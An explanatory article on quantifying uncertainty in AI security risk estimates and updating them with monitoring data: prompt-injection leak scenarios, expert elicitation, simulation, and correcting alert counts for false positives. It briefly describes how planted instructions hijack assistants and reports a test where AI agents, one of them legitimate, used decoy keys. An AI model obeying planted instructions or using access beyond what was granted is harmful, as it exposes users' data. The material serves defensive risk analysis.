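# Uncertainty in AI security risk estimates and how monitoring data update them

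## What a risk estimate for an AI threat says, and why it goes out of date

An AI security risk estimate gives how often a particular threat is likely to cause harm over a given period, how much harm it would do each time, and how unsure the estimator is about both. The threat may be to an AI system, or it may come from people who use AI to attack something else. Organisations use these estimates to decide which protections to pay for and whether a system is safe enough to run. Most estimates begin as expert judgement, because serious incidents are rare and few organisations have a long record of them. Somebody then has to keep revising the estimate as evidence comes in from the running system and as the system, its attackers and its defences change.

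### Threat, likelihood, impact and expected loss

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US standards agency, NIST. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access to information or its disclosure or destruction. That definition is broad enough to include threats too vague to put a number on, such as "hackers". An estimator can put a number on a threat once they have specified who acts, by what route, against what, and over what period.

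Likelihood is the number of harmful events to expect in the period, or the probability of at least one. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, either figure can be calculated from the other. For example, a rate of 2 a year means an 86% chance of at least one event in a year. For attacks, NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone tries and the chance that an attempt causes harm. The split is useful later because monitoring tends to detect far more attempts than harms.

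Impact is the harm done by one event, measured in a stated unit such as money, records exposed or people affected. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, separate it from likelihood by asking how much damage follows if something goes wrong, and then what conditions make it more likely to go wrong. A system that serves millions of people can score high on impact and low on likelihood if its controls are good.

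Multiplying a threat's probability by its consequence gives the expected loss, which TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* expresses in euros per year. This figure is useful for budgeting, but it hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A hundred leaks a year at $10,000 each and one $10 million leak every ten years both come to $1 million a year, but a small firm might survive only the first. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) preserves this difference by defining risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It also extends the definition to cover uncertainty, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

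### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attack on an AI system targets the system or uses it to reach something else. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the system will read, so that it acts on them as if its owner had written them. Data leakage occurs when the system discloses information it holds or can access. In model theft, someone copies the model or trains an imitation on its answers.

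In an attack carried out with AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool, for example to write fraudulent emails or search software for flaws, and the victim may not own any AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, puts these attacks under "Thwart" and attacks on AI systems under "Secure", with a third area for defenders who use AI themselves. An incident can be both kinds of attack, as when a criminal uses one model to write instructions that will mislead another.

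A firm whose own AI assistant is attacked has evidence in its logs, but the victim of an attacker who runs a model elsewhere sees the fraudulent email and usually not the tool that wrote it. The risk from attackers' use of AI is also harder to measure. It depends on uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale that comes from using AI, and measuring uplift requires a baseline of attacks made without AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that this baseline is disappearing as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. It adds that the common public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

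### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A firm runs an assistant that can read customer records and handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. Planted instructions could make the assistant leak those records to someone with no right to see them. The firm's experts initially expect 2 leaks a year, or roughly one in every six million conversations. Their 90% interval, the range they give a 90% chance of containing the true value, is about 0.4 to 4.7 leaks a year. They put the cost of each leak between $50,000 and $2 million, also as a 90% interval.

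The expected loss depends on the average cost of a leak, which is not the midpoint of the range. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, which allows for many moderate losses and a few enormous ones, half of all leaks cost less than about $316,000, but the few very expensive ones raise the average to about $590,000. At two leaks a year, the expected annual loss is roughly $1.2 million.

### Why the estimate is a distribution

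If the experts had written only "2 leaks a year", they would have hidden how little they know and failed to separate two different kinds of uncertainty.

Even if the firm knew that the true rate was exactly 2 leaks a year, the number would still vary from year to year. About 14% of years would have no leaks, and about 5% would have five or more. This variation, which remains even when the underlying rate is known, is called chance variation or aleatory uncertainty. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, illustrates it in lecture slides with the number of times a safety valve operates before it fails.

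The firm does not know whether the rate is nearer 0.4 or 4.7. This is knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence could reduce it. The experts' belief about the rate fits a gamma distribution, a curve for quantities that cannot fall below zero, with a mean of 2. Including this uncertainty along with chance variation raises the probability of a leak-free year from 14% to 25%, and of five or more leaks from 5% to 11%. A firm that planned around the mean alone would underestimate both probabilities by about half.

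The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, so the classification can differ between modellers. The timing of attacks may look like pure chance to the firm, but much less so to a company that monitors criminal forums. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds usually occur together. They give the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers learn its statistics from records, and longer records give them a better model of the randomness. With years of logs, the firm could likewise learn a good deal about the rate of leaks but almost nothing about whether one will happen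 on a given day.

A distribution also gives evidence something to act on. The distribution of belief about a quantity before a piece of evidence is the prior; the distribution afterwards is the posterior. Getting from one to the other means asking how well each possible value would have predicted what happened. Say six months go by with no leak. If the true rate were 4.7 a year, so long a quiet spell would have had a probability of about 10%; at 0.4 a year, about 82%. Belief moves towards the low rates without giving up on the high ones, and the average estimate falls from 2 to about 1.3 a year. That posterior is the prior for whatever comes next. (All this assumes that the firm would have noticed a leak, which is a large assumption.)

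### What a grid cell leaves out

Many organisations record none of this. They rate likelihood and impact, each on a five-word scale, and look up the risk in a grid. According to Murphy and Matthews, such scoring is still typical for AI risks and rests mostly on intuition. The grid in NIST's guide has 25 cells, one for each pairing of likelihood and impact. In the column for moderate impact, the risk is very low if the likelihood is very low, low if it is low, and moderate if it is anything higher. In the column for very high impact, the risk rises with likelihood from low to very high.

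To place the assistant on the grid, the firm needs a rule that turns frequencies into words. NIST has one, written for errors, accidents and acts of nature, in which "moderate" covers 1 to 10 events a year and "low" covers anything from once a year down to once in ten years. If the firm applies this rule to leaks and rates their impact as moderate, two leaks a year is a moderate likelihood, so the risk is moderate. A second invented threat, lost laptops, also has a rate of 2 a year and a moderate impact, but its 90% interval is 1.8 to 2.2 because the figure comes from the pooled records of hundreds of similar firms. Both threats go in the same cell, although the experts' distribution gives about a one in four chance that the true leak rate is below 1 a year, where the grid gives a low risk, and the same chance for laptops is almost zero.

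If six months then pass without a leak or a lost laptop, the leak estimate should drop by a third, to about 1.3 a year. The laptop estimate should hardly move, because half a year at one firm adds little to the pooled records. Both threats stay in the moderate cell. Someone who had recorded only the cell could not have calculated either revision, because how far evidence should move an estimate depends on the width of the prior. After a full year without leaks, the average leak estimate would fall to 1 a year, exactly on the border between moderate and low, and any further drop would change the entry to low.

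*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults of risk matrices. For example, a matrix cannot show uncertainty that spans several classes or is much narrower than one class. It can also rank risks in the wrong order. In a case Krisper takes from earlier critics, a US military standard would rate a ten-pound fuel spill once a week above a one-ounce spill five times an hour, although the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week.

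Krisper would abandon grids altogether. NIST's guide, by contrast, credits word scales with helping assessors explain results to decision-makers, but it warns that a borderline risk must still go into one bin and that the choice can significantly affect priorities. It also notes that its "likelihood" is a score assigned by judgement, not a statistical likelihood. Numerical estimates have limits too, because putting a guess into a formula does not make it more than a guess. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for AI risks with little history, which is a sensible limit on precision. The harm comes from discarding the distribution behind a band or cell, so a firm can keep showing its coloured grid as long as it also keeps and updates the distribution.

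### The signals that monitoring supplies

Leaks are too rare for the firm to learn much from them quickly, so it also needs evidence from more frequent events. A monitoring signal is anything recorded in operation that bears on a threat, and four kinds matter most here. Blocked prompts are inputs to the model that a filter stops because they resemble a known attack. Policy violations are requests or answers that software or human reviewers judge to break the rules of use. Unusual access patterns are departures from the records and tools an account or assistant normally uses, such as an assistant opening forty customers' files in one conversation. Leakage indicators come from scanning outgoing text for data that should never leave the firm, such as account numbers or fake records planted as bait, and from finding the firm's data outside it.

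The four signals differ in how directly they show harm. A blocked prompt is evidence that somebody may have attempted an attack, but the firm can learn little from it about what would have happened had the prompt got through. A bait record in an outgoing message is close to proof of a leak. All four signals miss some real events and flag some harmless ones, so the firm needs to correct the raw counts before using them to revise its risk estimate.

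### Why the estimate ages

Even a careful estimate describes a system at one moment. NIST calls the validity of any risk assessment "bounded in time", because systems, threats and surroundings change. Jackson and colleagues likewise criticise most AI risk models as snapshots of one likely line of attack against one assumed set of defences.

The most obvious reason an estimate goes out of date is a new model. When the firm replaces the model behind its assistant, some tricks stop working and others start, and the old failure record describes a different system. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, can also change which tricks work, even if the product keeps its name.

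New permissions can change the risk even when the model stays the same. If the assistant can send emails as well as read records, a planted instruction can be used to get data out, which raises the likelihood of a leak. If it can also read payment details, the impact of each leak rises. Both changes may look like routine product improvements to the people who make them.

New attackers appear when attacks become cheaper or more rewarding. Jackson and colleagues list several ways AI contributes to this, including raising the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, allowing more attacks in the same time, and lowering the skill beginners need. An estimate based on last year's attackers may be badly wrong about the number of attempts even if its success rate is still right.

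New defences often lower the estimate, but rarely by as much as a test against old attacks would suggest, because attackers respond. They wait, pick another target, spend more, or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. For example, a filter that stops instructions hidden in emails may lead attackers to hide them in attached documents instead, so the estimate for one threat falls while the estimate for another rises.

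The experts' range of 0.4 to 4.7 covers their uncertainty about the assistant as it was when they made the estimate, and does not account for later changes. If the firm widens the assistant's permissions in March, the true rate may move outside that range even if nobody made a mistake, and twelve months of earlier data will make the firm more certain of a number that no longer applies.

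## Making the first estimate and measuring its uncertainty

The firm's experts had few incidents to learn from, so their figure of 2 leaks a year would be unreliable if they had simply judged how many felt likely. The usual alternative is to break the threat into parts that people know something about, estimate a range for each part, and combine the ranges into an estimate for the whole threat. In December 2025, the research group SaferAI made one of the first systematic attempts to do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

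### Splitting a threat into factors

The method starts with a scenario, which combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. Standard lists of each give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so the SaferAI team kept a few that were historically common, realistic and likely to change with AI.

Each scenario is then split into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. That gives 20 successful attacks and $2 million of damage a year. The first two factors are kept separate because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often, and these two changes require different defences.

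The probability of success can be split further into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining an administrator's powers and copying the data. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but the splitting can go too far. An expert who estimates the chance of "getting in" allows for every route they can think of, whereas a model that lists the routes will omit some. Murray and colleagues also warn that if experts picture different routes when they answer, their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack.

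The team then built the no-AI baseline from past incident rates, case studies and industry reports, most of them from before criminals used AI widely. These data are limited because attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks or never notice them.

An outside expert reviewed each baseline. The team tested this review process once by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model and inventing reasons to match. They told the reviewer only that some values might be false, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is mildly reassuring, but the warning made the test easier than ordinary reviewing, and some of the changes were huge, such as one from 90% to 25%. The reviewer called another figure, which the team had raised from 50% to 85%, "probably a little high" and suggested about 60%.

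### Asking experts what AI would change

Nobody has measured how many more ransomware gangs a given AI model would create, or how much more often they would succeed. The team therefore used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as a stand-in. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

For each factor, an expert imagines a model that reliably solves one task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates the factor for attackers with full access to that model. Repeating the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that maps test scores to risk. When a new model comes out, the team can look up its score on the curve instead of starting again.

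Every answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. Experts choose their own confidence level, from 50% to 100%, because people asked for a range at a fixed confidence level tend to make it too narrow. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer again, without having to agree. This procedure is a form of structured expert elicitation called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is slow, because each expert had to give 50 sets of answers for the ransomware model alone, which has ten factors.

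### Combining the ranges by simulation

Multiplying the low ends of four ranges gives a low end for the total that is far too low, because all four factors would rarely be at their lowest at once. Multiplying the high ends gives a high end that is far too high for the same reason. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem. A computer draws a random value for each factor, calculates the total, and repeats the process thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the total, and the middle 90% of them gives a 90% interval.

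To draw values, the computer needs a curve for each factor. Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution to probabilities, because it cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a stretched version called PERT, whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the lowest value is 10 attackers, the most likely is 25 and the highest is 100, the average is 35. Lowering the highest value to 40 would reduce the average to 25, even though the most likely value would stay the same. The width of a lopsided range therefore affects the size of the estimate as well as its uncertainty, and this matters for SaferAI's results.

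Each run of the simulation takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert, so it doesn't mix a pessimist's answers with an optimist's. The spread of the final results includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

In one run for the firm with the AI assistant, the computer might draw a leak rate of 1.3 a year from the experts' distribution. It then draws a number of leaks for a year at that rate, say 2, and a cost for each, say $90,000 and $700,000, for a total of $790,000. After many runs, the average yearly loss matches the earlier figure of about $1.2 million, but half of the simulated years have losses below about $550,000.

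SaferAI's simulation leaves out the middle step, which draws the number of successful attacks at random. It multiplies the factors to get an average annual loss, so its intervals show only knowledge uncertainty. A real year's losses could easily fall outside those intervals.

### Results from nine cyber scenarios

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. AI from late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of them. A hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further.

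Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that part of this may be arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts' own explanations fit the simpler reading that it is harder to estimate the effects of an AI nobody has used.

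The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they treated their colleagues' views as evidence. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. These results support using several experts, because any one expert's range may reflect temperament more than the threat.

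For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced people with simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together enlarged these differences, and the human estimates of the increase in risk were in some places more than ten times higher. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did and gave narrower ranges, especially for very capable AI.

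Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, because there is no record of actual attacks to check their estimates against. The five simulated experts were versions of one language model, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among five independent experts. Their narrow ranges also helped make the AI of 2025 appear to reduce the risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowers the average by itself.

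In almost all of the nine scenarios, the distribution of total risk widened as AI capability rose. Because of this, and because the use of simulated experts is experimental, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which threats to deal with first. Even using them for comparisons seems optimistic for the two scenarios where risk fell.

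### A survey about computer worms

A second study took a simpler approach and examined a single threat. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, covers worms that spread by themselves and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. It estimates that the best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. Both relied on what the report calls elite exploits, meaning attack code that needs no action from the victim, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on very widely used software. The report concludes that writing such code is the main obstacle for would-be attackers.

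The researchers therefore asked what would happen if AI removed it. In their hypothetical case, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, using a publicly downloadable model with no safeguards. Respondents estimated how capable and how willing each of five classes of attacker would be, from hobbyists to leading states. The researchers supplied the damage figures. Respondents also directly estimated the overall risk in 2026, in case the researchers had split it into parts badly.

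The sample was small. Of 33 people invited, 21 answered the first round, which produced the direct estimates. They were eight cybersecurity experts, two of whom completed only a shorter version, and 13 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second round, which covered only capability and willingness.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | AI removes the obstacle |
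|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The factor-by-factor model gave a smaller figure, an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counted only the first major worm. Within each group of estimators, the upper end of its 90% intervals was ten to a hundred times the lower end. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat all these numbers as guides to the order of magnitude. With so few experts, one or two different answers could shift a median noticeably. The experts were also people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts. Unlike SaferAI's experts, respondents had no chance to discuss their answers.

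Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. They had expected AI to remove the obstacle around 2030, which the authors now think looks too late. This mostly affects how soon the hypothetical case might come true. It has less effect on the estimates of what would follow, because they already assume that case.

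### Finding the factor that adds most uncertainty

An analyst can use the simulation to find which factor is worth more research. The simplest way is to fix one factor at a plausible value, run the simulation again, and see how much the spread of the total shrinks. The analyst then lets that factor vary again and fixes the next one.

The firm's annual loss is uncertain because the leak rate is unknown, the number of leaks at a given rate varies by chance, and some leaks cost more than others. The differences in cost account for about 56% of the variance, a standard measure of spread, while chance and the unknown rate account for about 22% each. Learning the true leak rate would therefore reduce the variance of next year's loss by only about a fifth. For next year's budget, better information about what leaks cost might be more useful than better information about how often they happen, provided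 that some of the variation in cost is predictable. Over many years, chance variation in the number of leaks and differences in their cost average out. If the firm trusts its figure of $590,000 for the average leak, all the remaining uncertainty about its long-run average loss comes from the rate.

Murray and colleagues used a more general measure, which compares the whole distribution of total risk before and after fixing a factor. Their four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so research into any one of them would have left most of it in place. Another approach is to look for the disagreements that change the total most. In the worm study, people differed widely on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable criminal groups and other mid-level attackers already were.

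### When one capability helps with every step

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is reliable only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has three steps, and nobody knows whether the attackers' AI is good enough to help. Each step has a 90% chance of success if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. The two cases are equally likely, so an expert who considers any step alone will correctly estimate a 50% chance of success.

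An analyst who treats the three steps as independent multiplies 50% × 50% × 50% and gets 12.5%. The right calculation averages the results for good and poor AI. The attack succeeds 72.9% of the time with good AI and 0.1% with poor AI, so the average is 36.5%, almost three times the analyst's figure. With five steps, the independent calculation gives about 3% and the correct one almost 30%. The steps all depend on how good the AI is, so success at the first is a sign that the AI is good and that the rest will probably succeed too.

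Assuming independence instead makes the estimate too high when an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. With two routes and the same odds, independence gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but the true chance is 59%, because a poor AI makes both likely to fail. Halstead and Righetti's model combines its five classes of attacker this way, so any shared uncertainty that remains after they assume the AI breakthrough would make its estimated chance of an attack somewhat too high.

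Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. SaferAI's method accounts for some of them. Experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded. Each estimate also assumes a particular benchmark score, which holds much of the shared cause fixed. The method represents the links between factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that can be updated with new evidence.

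The simulation still leaves out some dependence between its inputs. An expert may doubt whether skill at benchmark puzzles carries over to real attacks, and that doubt applies to every step. Yet the simulation draws each step's value separately, so one run may treat the AI as useful for breaking in and useless for everything after. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they ignore the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although an attack that works more often should attract more people. Suppose there are equal chances of 10 attackers with a 1% success rate and 100 attackers with a 10% success rate, and every attacker tries once. The expected number of successes is about 5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives about 3.

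### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Many people distrust this kind of estimate. They think that stating the risk in dollars makes nine opinions and some old industry reports look like a measurement, and that readers remember the number but forget the interval. Halstead and Righetti concede much of this, writing that deep uncertainty can make single numbers misleading and that people may give numerical estimates too much weight.

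Their own survey is good evidence for the objection. From the respondents' baseline chance of a $10 billion worm, the authors calculated an expected annual loss of about $2.4 billion for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters. When the same people estimated the damage from all data-damaging worms, they gave $15 billion and $10 billion. The second question covers more attacks, but the authors expect the largest worms to do most of the damage, so the answers should not have been six to ten times higher. The authors call the higher baseline figures implausible, partly because the historical record suggests about $1 billion a year.

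But the inconsistency came to light only because the answers were numbers. Had the respondents called the risk "serious" both times, nobody would have noticed. Verbal estimates rest on the same thin evidence and the same biases, and they also hide disagreement, since two experts can both say "likely" when one means 30% and the other means 80%. Murray and colleagues argue that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. Errors are also easier to see in numerical predictions. If a model predicts ten times more damage and yearly losses do not change, someone has to revisit the model, whereas people can defend a prediction of "significantly" more damage after almost any outcome.

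Explicit numbers do expose disagreement, but only about the questions the modeller chose to ask. Experts could agree on every factor and still reject the total because they think defenders would respond or the model leaves out the most important route. Asking experts for the total directly as well, as the worm study did, takes little extra effort and can reveal this disagreement. Readers may still quote the central figure alone, so modellers should publish the range first and round heavily.

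### Why the sum of the scenarios is usually too low

Decision-makers usually want one figure for the total risk. If the modelled scenarios do not overlap, adding up their risks tends to give a lower bound, because including the omitted scenarios could not have lowered the total. SaferAI modelled nine out of hundreds of combinations and favoured those with historical precedents, so a new kind of attack made possible by AI would add nothing to the sum.

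A model can also miss routes to success within a scenario, so risk modellers often add a small probability, known as a leak term, to cover them. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably underestimates threats whose harm comes mainly from rare, enormous events, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages. They recommend modelling those threats separately.

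The firm's figure of $1.2 million a year covers only customer records leaked through planted instructions. Losses from an employee stealing the same records, or from an attacker making the assistant issue refunds, would add to it.

The bound is not guaranteed, because a sum can be too high if two scenarios count the same losses or if the modelled scenarios are overestimates. SaferAI's scenarios may be overestimates because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI while defenders do not improve. The bound also applies only to total harm, not to the change in harm caused by AI. That change can be negative for a particular threat, for instance if defenders use AI to repair software before anyone attacks it, so leaving out scenarios could make the estimated increase either too low or too high.

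## Turning alerts into estimates of how often attacks happen

The experts' figures depend partly on how often they think people attack, and the firm can check that assumption against its own logs. It first needs to know what each signal counts, and then it must correct the raw counts for false alarms and missed attacks.

### What each signal counts

A count of alerts means little until the firm divides it by the number of events the monitor could have flagged. Different signals are also useful for different parts of the risk estimate.

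| Signal | What the firm counts | Share of | What it informs | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked prompts | Inputs that the filter stops | All inputs | Number of attempts | Harmless text that quotes an attack; new wording that gets through; one attacker's retries |
| Policy violations | Requests or answers that break the rules | All requests or all answers | Attempts (requests) or their success rate (answers) | Borderline cases; violations spread over several messages |
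| Unusual access | Sessions that depart from normal use | All sessions | Success rate of attempts; records exposed per event | Rare but legitimate work, such as an audit; slow theft that looks normal |
| Leakage: outgoing text | Messages that contain protected data | All outgoing messages | Number and size of leaks | Customers' own data, properly sent; reworded or encoded data |
| Leakage: planted decoys | Decoy records that turn up where they should not | All decoys in place | Number of leaks | Leaks that contain no decoy; honest users or software that pick one up |

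The choice of denominator can change how large a problem looks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. Similarly, one person who plants instructions in 400 conversations accounts for 400 attempts but is only one attacker. Risk models often treat the numbers of attempts and attackers as separate factors, so the firm should try to trace each attempt to its source as well as count it.

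A decoy, or bait record, reveals a leak only if the leak includes it, which is more likely for larger leaks. If 1% of the records are decoys and a leak contains 40 records chosen at random, the chance that it includes a decoy is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The chance is 1% for one record and about 95% for 300. An attacker who wants only one particular customer's file would never touch a decoy.

Where a decoy is placed also affects whether attackers use it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set small AI agents to steal records from a mock service. When decoys sat beside a real weakness, the agent ignored them all and took the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then removed the weakness and put a fake key where the real one had been, and the attacker used it in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate trial, a legitimate AI agent that already held a valid key also used the fake one. These were laboratory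 tests on one target, but the last result matters to a firm whose own assistant reads customer records. The assistant might open a decoy during an innocent search, so a decoy in an outgoing message is much better evidence of a leak than one the assistant has only read.

An absence of decoy alerts is weaker evidence. Some decoy documents send an alert by contacting a server when opened. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that this fails if a service strips active content from files, as AI services typically do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran a pilot with 121 organisations and concluded that badly configured decoys can miss threats and create a false sense of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

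### Why most alerts about rare attacks are false

A monitor's detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Its precision, the probability that a given alert is a real attack, depends on both rates and on prevalence, which is the share of all events that are attacks.

If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations will flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless conversations in every million. Only about 1% of its alerts are real, which is an example of the base-rate problem. OpenAI compares its search for rare conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

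Published test results can hide the problem because the test sets usually contain far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The paper also tested several detectors, one of which caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, that detector's precision would be 7.6%, with about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

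A detector's false positive rate also depends on the sessions it is tested on. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four areas of work and tested it on a fifth, with tools that were not in its training data, it flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions. A firm that relies on a supplier's figure, measured on other people's traffic, could be wrong by a factor of several.

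### Correcting the count

If the firm knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the alerts to the attacks. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the fact that every flagged case is either a real case that the test detected or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

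Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives

flagged share − false positive rate = prevalence × (detection rate − false positive rate),

and therefore

**prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate).**

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur even if nobody attacked. Dividing by the denominator scales up the result to allow for missed attacks. If the monitor is as likely to flag a harmless conversation as an attack, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer.

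In one month the firm's monitor flags 3,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, or 0.3%, as attempts to plant instructions. Its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.2%. The estimated prevalence is

(0.003 − 0.002) ÷ (0.8 − 0.002) = 0.00125,

which is about 1,253 real attempts. The monitor caught about 1,002 of them and missed about 251. The other 1,998 or so alerts were false, so its precision was about 33%.

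This is an estimate of attempts, most of which do no harm. At the same pace, there would be about 15,000 attempts a year. If the experts' estimate of 2 leaks a year is also right, roughly one attempt in 7,500 succeeds.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. The same 3,000 alerts would imply about 2,503 attempts if that rate were 0.1% and about 627 if it were 0.25%. At 0.3%, false positives would account for every alert and the estimate would be zero. Errors in the detection rate matter less here. Lowering it from 80% to 60% raises the estimate from 1,253 to about 1,672.

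Above 0.3%, the formula gives a negative number of attacks. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) say in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often in practice. A negative result is a warning that the error rates do not fit the current traffic, or that prevalence is too low to measure with the available data. An analyst who rounds the result up to zero and reports no attacks hides this problem.

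For common problems, the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic scanner to look for security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of them. A manual check of 200 skills gave the scanner a detection rate of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected prevalence was 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms almost cancelled out. But if only 0.1% of skills had been flawed, the same scanner would have flagged nearly 6% of all skills, about sixty times the true share.

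### How Pinterest measures rare violations

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels a sample of the content, and its mistakes distort the estimate just as a monitor's would. The relative error is

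false positive rate ÷ prevalence − (1 − detection rate + false positive rate).

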